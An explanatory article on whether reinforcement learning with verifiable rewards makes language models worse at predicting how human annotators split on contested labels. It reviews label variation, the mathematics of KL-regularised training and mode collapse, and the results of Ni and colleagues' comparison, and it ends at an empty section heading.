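# Whether reinforcement learning on verifiable answers makes language models worse at representing human disagreement over labels

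## Disagreement among annotators and the two kinds of training compared

Researchers train and test language models on text that people, called annotators, have labelled by hand. The labels record, for example, whether a post is hate speech, what emotion a comment expresses or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. Annotators often disagree. In one post on the social network Gab, the writer calls liberals animals, gives up on peaceful conversation with them and tells them to get out of America. Of the annotators who read it, 75% labelled it hate speech. The post is one of 27,665 in the Gab Hate Corpus, each judged by at least three annotators (Kennedy, Atari, Davani and colleagues, 2022, *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*).

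A language model can try to predict both the winning label and that split. Given the post and the labelling instructions, it might estimate that 70% of annotators would call it hate speech. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that "reasoning" models, which they associate with training on checkable mathematics and code, predicted the split less well on contested items than models tuned on people's preferences. They suggest that practice on problems with one right answer harms a model's ability to represent several defensible ones. It is harder to establish that the training method is the cause, because the models in such comparisons differ in more than one way.

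### Why annotators disagree

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in annotation, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. It is reasonable to assume one correct label when annotators judge whether an image contains a bird, but much less so when they judge whether a comment is toxic.

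Some of the variation comes from the text itself. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe either the bird or the cage. Social media posts can also be hard to interpret because an annotator may see only one message from a long thread and have to guess at the rest.

Annotation instructions also leave room for disagreement. The Gab guidelines, as reproduced by Ni and colleagues, cover offensive language, calls for violence, and attacks on people's dignity because of race, religion or other protected characteristics. An annotator still has to decide whether liberals count as a protected group and whether "animals" alone is offensive enough. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on the subject, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that fine-grained rating scales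 produce more variation than yes-or-no labels, and that a text can be clear under one labelling scheme and ambiguous under another.

Annotators also differ in background and values, so some find a given swear word hurtful while others barely notice it. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics, and another in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. However, they caution against inferring a person's answer from their group, because demographic traits do not consistently explain who gives which label in tasks such as judging word similarity.

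The remaining cause is plain error, which was very rare in at least one careful count. For *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a trained linguist judged why five crowd-workers had disagreed about the offensiveness of each of 2,574 tweets. The linguist attributed 1,699 cases to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information and only 12 to carelessness, such as labelling a harmless remark about art "offensive". The original dataset had strict quality control, so less careful projects would presumably show more error. The linguist also guessed the reasons from the text, since nobody asked the annotators. About 40% of the tweets received more than one reason, of which only the most likely was counted, and a second linguist agreed with the first only moderately.

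Chew and colleagues model the same problem statistically. In their simplest model, the error in a label is the sum β + ρ + σ, where β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's stable tendencies, and σ is whatever affected the annotator on that occasion, such as tiredness. In their example, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D, which is a stable difference. The same annotator accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is once and rejects it the next time, which is noise. A second version of the model drops the assumption of a single truth and allows the "true" label to differ from person to person, as it may for hate speech.

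Separating stable differences from noise requires asking the same person more than once. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks. A label distribution, the share of annotators who choose each label, therefore includes some noise as well as real differences of view, so even a model that represented public opinion very accurately would not match it exactly.

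Most projects nevertheless reduce the labels to one. Under majority voting the Gab post is labelled "hate speech", exactly like a post on which everybody agreed, and the label doesn't record that 25% dissented. When opinion is close, the label can also depend on which annotators were chosen. If 60% of a population would call a post hateful, and five people drawn at random from it vote, the majority will vote "not hateful" about 32% of the time. Plank argues that losing the disagreement affects the whole process, because developers optimise a model towards the single label and evaluators score it against the same label. Researchers often ignore individual votes even when a dataset keeps them. The GoEmotions dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments includes every annotator's choice, yet most earlier work uses only the aggregate, according to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026).

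A model can learn from the annotator votes that majority labels discard. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers with the same architecture on either the majority label or the full label distribution. Across three datasets of text and images, training on distributions reduced the divergence between the classifier's predictions and the annotators' answers by 32% on average. Accuracy on the majority label did not fall, and on one dataset it rose from 51.8% to 55.3%. Because the experiment used simple classifiers, it does not show how much a large language model would gain.

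### From base model to reasoning model

A language model starts as a base model, which learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of text. Developers then train it in further stages, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, usually good answers to instructions.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that this process "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The two kinds of training compared here differ in where the reward comes from.

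In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes indirectly from people's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual sequence. After SFT, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people rank or compare them. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. The language model then trains against the reward model's scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but it trains the language model on them directly and, as *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes, removes the explicit reward model.

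In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores each response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts two prompts. A request to explain opportunity cost has no definitive answer, so a reward model has to score qualities such as clarity and helpfulness. A request for the sum of all primes below 20 has one, so a short program can extract the final number, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. For code, the check runs the model's program against a set of tests, which many different programs may pass. A verifiable reward therefore implies a fixed standard of correctness, though not always a single correct response. The Gab post has no such standard that every annotator accepts.

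In RLVR, the model usually writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before its answer. The reward typically depends on the final answer, and training strengthens the reasoning that tends to precede correct answers. A model that has learned to write a long chain of thought in this way is called a reasoning model. An ordinary model will also write a chain of thought if the prompt asks for one, but it is generally shorter.

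Distillation is another way to make a reasoning model. Developers collect text from a model trained with RLVR and train a second, often smaller, model to imitate it, which is in effect SFT. The second model may acquire the first model's tendencies, including any tendency to treat questions as having one right answer, without going through RLVR itself. Experiments with distilled models therefore test the effect of RLVR only indirectly.

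Much of the research sorts finished models into "RLHF models" and "RLVR models". These names show which training was emphasized, since current models usually receive both kinds of reward. Lambert writes that reasoning models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". Models labelled RLHF can also receive RLVR. The term RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 project, whose developers rewarded correct answers while trying to keep the model good at everything else. Ni and colleagues use a successor, Tülu 3.1, as one of their RLHF models.

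One exception is the model in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which went from SFT straight to RLVR because responses to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data could be checked automatically. *What Broke & Why* describes skipping preference tuning as common in work on verifiable rewards. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, use both kinds of signal, ranking a model's responses by correctness first and by a learned preference score second. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, train models to write a long chain of thought on everyday requests and score the replies with a preference-based reward model. Their models learn to reason at length without any verifiable reward in that stage, so a comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models is not necessarily a comparison of RLVR and RLHF.

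Preference training does not preserve disagreement by default either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two preference datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the response pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreements arose from matters such as length, format or a vague prompt. Reward models commonly learn from the majority choice, and those tested in the paper favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Any advantage RLHF models have in predicting disagreement would therefore need an explanation other than their reward preserving minority opinions.

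### Majority label, confidence and disagreement

A model may give the majority label, report how confident it is in its own answer, or predict how annotators' labels are distributed. A model that does one of these well may do another badly.

If 60% of annotators call a post hate speech and 40% do not, a model that answers "hate speech" with 100% confidence has the majority label right. Calibration, the usual test of confidence, compares how sure a model is with how often it is right. If "right" means matching the majority label, and the model does match it whenever it reports 100%, its calibration error is zero. As a forecast of the vote, however, 100% is wrong by 40 percentage points and gives no sign that anyone dissented. A platform could not use such a model to identify contested posts for human moderators.

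Ni and colleagues use a 60/40 item of this kind to explain why their result is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' (2025) finding that reasoning models are better at expressing confidence in their own answers. Plank goes further and considers calibration against a majority label unsound wherever people inherently disagree. On that view, the model's zero error is partly an artefact of the scoring, which discards the 40% minority.

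### Measuring predicted disagreement

Researchers commonly obtain a predicted label distribution in two ways. They can ask the model for the distribution directly, and it writes a figure such as "60% of annotators would say yes". This is a stated distribution, or in many papers a "verbalized" one. They can also ask the model for a label many times, with some randomness in its output, and count the answers. If six out of ten answers are "yes", the sampled distribution is 60% "yes".

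Sampled distributions depend heavily on how the question is worded. Ni and colleagues drew ten answers per item and asked each time for the label that most annotators would choose. A model that correctly estimates a 60/40 split in favor of "yes" should answer "yes" all ten times, which produces a sampled distribution of 100% "yes". This may partly explain why stated distributions came closer than sampled ones to people's answers in most of their comparisons.

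Two measures then compare the prediction with the human labels. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the share of annotators who say yes and q the share the model predicts. Distribution distance, which Ni and colleagues call DistAlign, is the average absolute difference between p and q across all items, so lower is better.

The other measure, variance correlation (VarCorr), is the Pearson correlation between the variance of the human labels, p(1 − p), and the predicted variance, q(1 − q). Variance measures disagreement, from 0 when everyone agrees to 0.25 at an even split. VarCorr ranges from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive linear relation), and higher is better.

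Three invented items show how the measures can diverge.

| Item | Human share p | Predicted share q | Gap | Human variance | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The distribution distance is the average of these gaps, 0.13. The variance correlation is about 0.93, close to perfect, because the model predicts the most disagreement on item A, where people did disagree most. But the model understates the amount of disagreement. It predicts a 90/10 split on item A, where people split 60/40, and no disagreement on item B, where some people dissented. The correlation doesn't reflect this because it ignores scale.

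A model can also be closer to the human shares but rank the items wrongly by disagreement. Ni and colleagues give an example with human shares of 0.33 and 0.40. One model predicts 0.40 and 0.33, for a distance of 0.07, but reverses the order of disagreement. Another predicts 0.15 and 0.40, for a slightly worse distance of 0.09, but gets the order right. Variance also doesn't show which side the majority is on, so a prediction of 0.8 has the same variance as a human share of 0.2.

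Variance correlation is informative only on a mixture of agreed and contested items. If a researcher keeps only items where the minority makes up between a third and a half of the annotators, every human variance lies between 0.22 and 0.25, which leaves almost no variation to correlate. Ni and colleagues report only distribution distance for their set of highly contested items.

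## What each reward does to minority labels in theory

Ni and colleagues suggest that reasoning models predicted disagreement less well because they had practiced on problems with one right answer. The mathematics of reinforcement learning supports part of this explanation, since a right-or-wrong reward can turn a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time into one that nearly always answers "yes". However, training on people's preferences can do the same. How often a model gives a label is also separate from what it predicts when a researcher asks how annotators would split.

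### The distribution that training aims for

In RLHF, and often in RLVR, developers penalise drift from a reference model, usually the model after SFT. For each prompt, they try to maximise

average R(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here y is a possible response and R(y) is its reward. The reference model writes y with probability π₀(y), and the model in training writes it with probability π(y). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily that drift counts against the model. (Chew and colleagues use the same letter for the difficulty of an item, which is unrelated.)

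The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Differentiating the objective with respect to each probability, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one, gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials gives the formula, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(R(y)/β), then rescales.

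Z disappears when one probability is divided by another, which leaves a formula for the odds:

π(yes)/π(no) = π₀(yes)/π₀(no) · exp((R(yes) − R(no))/β)

Only the difference between the rewards matters, and its effect is exponential. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) gives an example with two responses that start out equally likely. If one earns 0.1 more reward and β is 0.001, which the paper describes as a common value, that response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

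The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the model closer to the reference. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some recent work on RLVR also omits the KL penalty.

### A verifier and a preference reward on the same item

Suppose 60% of annotators call a post hate speech and 40% don't. Before reinforcement learning begins, the reference model's sampled answers match this split, with 60% "yes" and 40% "no".

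A verifier that accepts only "yes" gives that answer a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. The odds of "yes" start at 1.5, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5 the multiplier is about 7.4, which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.92. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, which lowers the probability of "no" to almost zero.

For the preference reward, suppose that 60% of raters prefer the reply "yes" and 40% prefer "no". Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that people prefer one response to another equal the exponential of the gap between their rewards. A reward model that learned the split perfectly would therefore put "yes" ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Under this reward too, the share of "yes" answers rises above 60%:

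| β | Probability of "yes" with the verifier | Probability of "yes" with the preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The preference reward overshoots even at β = 1 because the reference model already leaned towards "yes" and the reward adds the same lean again. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model reproduces the raters' split when β is 1 and the reference model gives the responses equal probability, which no real language model does across all prompts. Its term for the extreme case, in which the minority view almost vanishes, is preference collapse. In practice β is also much smaller than 1, usually 0.01 to 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori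 and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). By that paper's calculation, an 80/20 preference becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% when β is 0.1 and the reference model is neutral.

So preference training can erase a minority label even when the reward model has measured it exactly, because the label is lost when the language model maximises the reward.

The verifier has the stronger effect at every β in the table, but this isn't true of RLVR in general. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the comparison depends on the scale of the rewards as well as their source. It also depends on the item. If 80% of raters preferred "yes", the preference reward would be ln 4 (about 1.39) higher for "yes" than for the other label, and would have a stronger effect than the verifier at the same β.

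More importantly, the verifier's reward doesn't depend on how close the vote was. If the answer key holds the majority label, "yes" gets the same reward on a 51/49 item as on a 99/1 item. The Bradley–Terry gap, by contrast, shrinks as the vote gets closer. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that matches the raters, a 51/49 item ends at about 61% "yes", compared with 99% for the 60/40 item. A model trained on an accurate preference reward would therefore still vary its answers most on the most contested items, which would help its variance correlation. Real reward models may not provide this advantage, since those that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested barely registered disagreement.

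### Rewarding a label or rewarding a forecast

A model can maximize its reward by ignoring the minority even when the verifier's answer key includes the dissenters. Suppose 60% of annotators label an item "yes" and 40% label it "no", and the verifier draws one annotator at random each time and rewards the model for giving the same label. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.60 on average. A model that answers in proportion, "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, scores only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. In general, a model that says "yes" with probability q scores 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q is 1.

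The result changes if the model has to write a forecast instead of a label. Let it state a share s, draw an annotator at random as before, and set x to 1 if that annotator says "yes" and 0 otherwise. The reward is −(s − x)², so a forecast costs more the further it lies from the annotator's answer. The average penalty is

0.6(1 − s)² + 0.4s² = (s − 0.6)² + 0.24

The average penalty is smallest at s = 0.6. Stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.40. This score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability.

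A short program can compute this squared-error reward, so automatic checking does not in itself penalise representing disagreement. The harm in the earlier examples comes from scoring single labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) applies squared error to preference training. The method learns several reward models and weights them so that the share favouring a response matches the share of annotators who favour it. Other researchers have trained language models directly on rewards for accurate distributions.

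The squared-error reward also concentrates the model's outputs. At β = 0.01, training multiplies the odds of writing "60%" rather than "100%" by e¹⁶, or almost nine million. The trained model might write "60%" nearly every time, and its stated distribution would be exactly right.

### Mode-seeking and the shape of the target

A common explanation for lost variety is the direction of the KL divergence. Here a mode is a peak in a distribution, such as a group of similar, likely responses. Reverse KL averages over what the trained model writes, so it heavily penalises responses that are unlikely under the target distribution but may barely penalise leaving out a whole mode. Forward KL averages over the target, so it penalises omissions. If the target has two modes and the model can represent only one, minimising reverse KL makes the model fit one of them ("mode-seeking"), while minimising forward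 KL spreads it across both ("mass-covering").

Lambert explains that SFT minimises forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. This difference suggests that reinforcement learning would lose more variety. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) calls the switch to reverse KL a plausible explanation for the loss of diversity after RLHF and tests alternative divergences. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that RLVR researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL as a way to keep models diverse.

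GX-Chen and colleagues object that the usual intuition depends on the model being too simple to fit the target. A flexible model can reproduce a target with two peaks by minimising KL in either direction. A language model can answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, so if training on the preference reward leaves it at 99% "yes", that is because 99% is the optimum. They show that common settings, including a small β, tend to produce targets with a single peak, and that this can happen with a forward KL penalty too. Xiao and colleagues find that replacing KL with other divergences of the same family does not remove the bias in RLHF. A different penalty may still preserve more variety in practice, as Li and colleagues argue, without making the target match the annotators.

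Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective reduces diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and argues that the penalty counteracts it. The formula is consistent with both accounts. With no penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if only 51% of people prefer it. The penalty reduces this effect, but at the usual values of β it is too weak to preserve much of the minority answer's probability. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into one term that rewards variety and another that keeps the model near the reference, so that developers can strengthen the first alone. With a weight of 1 on the variety term and 0.1 on the other, the 60/40 item would end at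 about 61% "yes".

When a verifier accepts several responses, as it may for computer code, their equal rewards cancel in the odds formula, so the accepted responses keep their original proportions. A verifier that accepted both "yes" and "no" would leave the 60/40 split intact. But a correct response that started out rare would stay rare relative to other correct responses, which is why GX-Chen and colleagues include equal verifiable rewards among the settings that tend to leave a distribution with one peak.

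Actual training can depart from what the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, equally for answering "1" or "2" in the correct format. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, across a range of β values, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, most often "1", which it had preferred at the start.

Dymetman offers one explanation for such collapse. If β is small, any gain in the rate of correct answers outweighs the benefit of staying near the reference, and repeating one correct answer is easier to learn than keeping many in proportion. He demonstrates this with a language of three symbols, in which a three-symbol sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model predicts each symbol from only the one before it. At β = 0.2 it placed 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β =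 0.1 it placed 97% on just one. The example is tiny, and Dymetman calls the argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. But a more flexible model that could have represented the original proportions also collapsed when β was small.

### Narrowed outputs and a presumption of one answer

The results on single labels concern how often a model gives each label, so they apply to sampled distributions but do not explain errors in a stated distribution. A model might answer "yes" 99% of the time when asked for a label and still write "60%" when asked what share of annotators would agree. Concentrating its outputs would make it write the same figure more consistently without moving that figure towards 100%.

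The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't describe how training only on mathematics and code would affect the model's answers to questions about hate speech. Those answers can still change, because the same network handles both kinds of prompt, but the change requires a separate explanation.

For stated distributions, the explanation would have to be that the model has learned to presume that questions have one answer. When two results conflict on a mathematics problem, one is usually wrong, and the model earns more reward if it finds the error and commits to the other result. With the Gab post, the same habit might lead the model to decide for itself whether liberals are a protected group and then report that 95% of annotators would say "yes", mistaking its own verdict for a forecast of theirs.

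The two effects can overlap. If training has narrowed a model's chain of thought, so that it develops the same reading of a post on every attempt, it may overlook the other reading and state too large a majority. In general, though, they lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Narrowed outputs alone | Presumption of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled labels | Too close to unanimous | Too close to unanimous |
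| Stated shares | About as accurate as before, and more consistent | Too close to 0% or 100%, especially on contested items |
| Chain of thought | Can still acknowledge that annotators would differ | Argues for one label and treats the other as a mistake |
| More randomness in sampling | Brings back some minority labels | Does little to correct the stated shares |

Some evidence suggests that a habit of committing to answers can spread beyond mathematics. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that verifiable rewards encourage models to be decisive on weak evidence. On a set of factual questions, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. But R1's confidence was also better calibrated on the questions that both attempted, with an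 average error of 0.317 compared with 0.496 for V3. The change did not require reinforcement learning, since a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 questions unanswered and a version distilled from R1 left 76. These questions also have correct answers, so the results show that the models tend to commit to an answer, but not that they would predict agreement among people.

Reinforcement learning may also leave what a model has learned about disagreement largely intact. Lambert describes how reverse KL can move a model towards high-reward responses without disturbing other things it has learned, whereas forward KL can reduce the probability of those other things. A model might then give one-sided answers by default but still describe the disagreement accurately when prompted to.

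Reasoning models trained on mathematics may also be weaker at other tasks in general. Bhaskar and colleagues found that such models scored on average 10 to 25 points lower on tests of chat and creative writing than models they trained to reason with a preference-based reward. Poor general skill would make stated shares inaccurate, but there is no particular reason it would make them too extreme. An average measure such as distribution distance cannot distinguish poor skill from a presumption of one answer because it ignores the direction of the errors, so a researcher would need to check whether the model overstates the majority.

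One result from Ni and colleagues helps to distinguish these explanations. The RLVR models identified the majority label better than the RLHF models in 62.5% of comparisons when answers were sampled, but less well when the models stated a distribution. Narrowed outputs would not explain why the stated distributions were worse, and a general lack of skill would not easily explain why the sampled labels were better. Ni and colleagues suggest that RLVR models are better suited to predicting the majority label, which has one definite answer, than to estimating proportions. That is consistent with a presumption of one answer, but it could also mean that the models are poor at turning a judgement into a percentage.

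## A direct comparison of reasoning models and preference-tuned models

Ni and colleagues presented their study at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. They compared each of five reasoning models, which they class as RLVR, with a preference-tuned model of the same size, which they class as RLHF. When annotators were closely divided, the reasoning models usually estimated the split less accurately than RLHF models that wrote a chain of thought. This is weaker evidence about RLVR than it appears, because four of the five reasoning models learned to reason by distillation, and at least two of the RLHF models were also trained on verifiable rewards.

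### Items, models and prompts

Ni and colleagues used five datasets from three sources. One dataset contains the Gab posts, and another contains pairs of chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, where several annotators had each chosen the more helpful reply. The other three use Reddit comments from GoEmotions, with the emotion labels turned into yes-or-no questions about whether a comment expresses a positive emotion, a negative one, or an "ambiguous" one such as surprise.

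They kept only items with at least four annotations, since a lone dissenter among three people may have clicked the wrong button. This left 3,330 Gab posts, 20,014 comments and 2,467 pairs of replies. For each dataset they drew a random set of 1,000 items, including many that annotators agree on, and a contested set of 200. Every contested item had at least two dissenting annotators, with the minority making up between a third and a half of the votes.

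The models have between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind current models.

| Size | RLHF model | Reasoning model | Starting point of the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base model) |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B (base model) |
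| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base model) |
| 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| 671B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base (base model) |

Ni and colleagues ran each RLHF model in two ways, answering immediately or writing a chain of thought first. The reasoning model always wrote one. They tested each of these three settings with and without five worked examples in the prompt ("few-shot" prompting), and with both stated and sampled distributions. That makes 12 settings for each size and 60 in all, although they did not sample at 671B because of the cost. The Gab examples had human shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Every prompt also included the annotation guidelines and a note that ambiguous wording and cultural context might divide annotators.

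For comparison, they fine-tuned two small language models, ModernBERT-large and DeBERTa-V3-large, to predict the human share directly by minimising squared error. These models trained on actual vote shares for 2,000 items per dataset, or 1,250 for HelpSteer2, whereas the large models saw at most five vote shares.

### Win rates and average errors

Stated distributions were much more accurate than sampled ones. In 120 comparisons that changed only the form of the prediction, the stated distribution was closer to the human one in 98.3% of cases on contested items and 92.5% on random items. Sampling did better only at identifying the majority label. Ni and colleagues therefore base their main results on stated distributions, summarised here as win rates. The majority-label column uses the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" items a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that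 are right.

| Comparison | Variance correlation, random set | Distance, random set | Majority label, random set | Distance, contested set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model beats RLHF model | 40% | 62% | 36% | 18% |
| RLHF model does better with chain of thought than without | 64% | 72% | 66% | 70% |
| Reasoning model does better when forced to continue once | 62.5% | 65% | 47.5% | 60% |
| Reasoning model does better when forced to continue twice | 60% | 72.5% | 50% | 57.5% |
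| Any model does better with five examples than without | 45.3% | 41.3% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

The first row covers 50 comparisons (five sizes, five datasets, with and without examples). The model-by-model results show that a reasoning model counts as the winner only if it beats its RLHF partner both with and without a chain of thought. If all three settings were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time, so the baseline for the reasoning model's win rate is 33%, not 50%.

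Against that benchmark, 18% on contested items is clearly poor, 40% on variance correlation is slightly better than chance, and 62% on random-set distance is almost double chance. Ni and colleagues call the random-set results mixed and say that reasoning models did not significantly outperform the others, although their table marks the 62% as significant at the 5% level. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of results in either direction, because the 50 comparisons reuse the same items and the same ten models.

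A distance of 0.240 on contested items means that the stated share was off by an average of 24 percentage points.

| Setting | Gab | HelpSteer2 | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples: RLHF, immediate answer | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| No examples: RLHF, chain of thought | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| No examples: reasoning model | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
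| Five examples: RLHF, immediate answer | 0.236 | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.227 | 0.233 |
| Five examples: RLHF, chain of thought | 0.211 | 0.279 | 0.237 | 0.234 | 0.231 |
| Five examples: reasoning model | 0.232 | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.283 |

(The paper's summary table swaps the Gab and HelpSteer2 columns for prompts without examples. The figures above follow its model-by-model results.)

Reasoning models did worse than RLHF models that used a chain of thought, but not consistently worse than RLHF models that answered immediately. The RLHF models with a chain of thought had a smaller average distance in all ten columns, and the gap averaged over the datasets was 3.5 percentage points without examples and 2.6 with them. Reasoning models were more accurate than RLHF models that answered immediately on four of the five datasets without examples (all but ambiguous emotion), but only on Gab with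 examples. Over all 50 individual comparisons on contested items, reasoning models beat immediate answers 25 times and chain-of-thought answers 11 times.

Chain of thought helped RLHF models more often when the prompt contained no examples. On contested items, it won 24 of 25 comparisons without examples and 11 of 25 with them, for an overall win rate of 70%. Examples improved immediate answers or left them about the same on the three emotion datasets and Gab, so reasoning had less to add.

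Ni and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning models had stopped reasoning too early. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its chain of thought, they replaced the marker with the word "Wait", which makes the model continue. This technique had improved accuracy on mathematics in earlier work, but here only one of the eight results, the 65% for random-set distance after one extension, was statistically significant. More reasoning of the same kind did little to improve the forecasts on contested items.

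Sampling reversed part of the pattern. The reasoning models were the best of the three settings at predicting majority labels in 25 of 40 comparisons, a 62.5% win rate. On contested items, their sampled distributions were closer to the human distributions than those of RLHF models with a chain of thought in 28 of 40 comparisons. This would not be expected if training had narrowed the reasoning models' answers more than their partners'. However, nearly all the sampled distances were large, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, and a model can reduce this distance by choosing the majority side more often without showing any more disagreement.

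The small fine-tuned models beat the best large models on all three emotion datasets, on random Gab posts and on contested HelpSteer2 pairs. On the random Gab posts, DeBERTa reached a variance correlation of 0.554, compared with 0.461 for the best large model. Among the large models, increasing size improved majority-label scores in 86.7% of settings but improved distance on contested items in only 56.7%.

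### Why distance on contested items favours hedging

A program that answered "50%" to every question would do very well on the contested set without identifying which items divide people. The minority share there always lies between a third and a half, so this answer is never wrong by more than 0.167, which is better than every average in the table above. One of the fine-tuned models, ModernBERT, came close to doing this on HelpSteer2. Its variance correlation was 0.003, so its predictions contained almost no information about where annotators disagreed, yet its distance on the contested pairs was 0.094, much better than any large model's.

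The way researchers choose contested items adds to this, because they know only how a few annotators voted and not how a whole population would. Suppose that 20% of people would call a post hateful. Five annotators drawn at random will split 3–2 one way or the other about 26% of the time, and the post will qualify as contested. A model that correctly stated 20% would then be scored as off by 20 or 40 percentage points. Requiring two dissenters makes careless clicks an unlikely explanation for a split, as Ni and colleagues intended, but it does not remove this effect of small panels.

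The reasoning models had smaller errors than the RLHF models on the random set and larger errors on the contested set. This would happen if the reasoning models gave more one-sided shares in general, since people agree on many items in the random set. Such a tendency is consistent with a presumption of one answer, but it would also arise if both kinds of model understood the items equally well and the RLHF models hedged more.

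Variance correlation distinguishes these possibilities better because it ignores scale, which makes it less affected by hedging. On this measure, the reasoning models beat RLHF models with a chain of thought in 26 of 50 comparisons. Across all pairs, reasoning models do not appear worse at telling contested items from agreed ones, though the largest models do worse than the smaller ones.

Errors on contested items still matter if a platform uses predicted splits to choose which posts human moderators review. If the model consistently overstates majorities, the platform could compensate by also sending moderators posts with less even predicted splits, but this would not supply information the model never had.

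### What the design controls for

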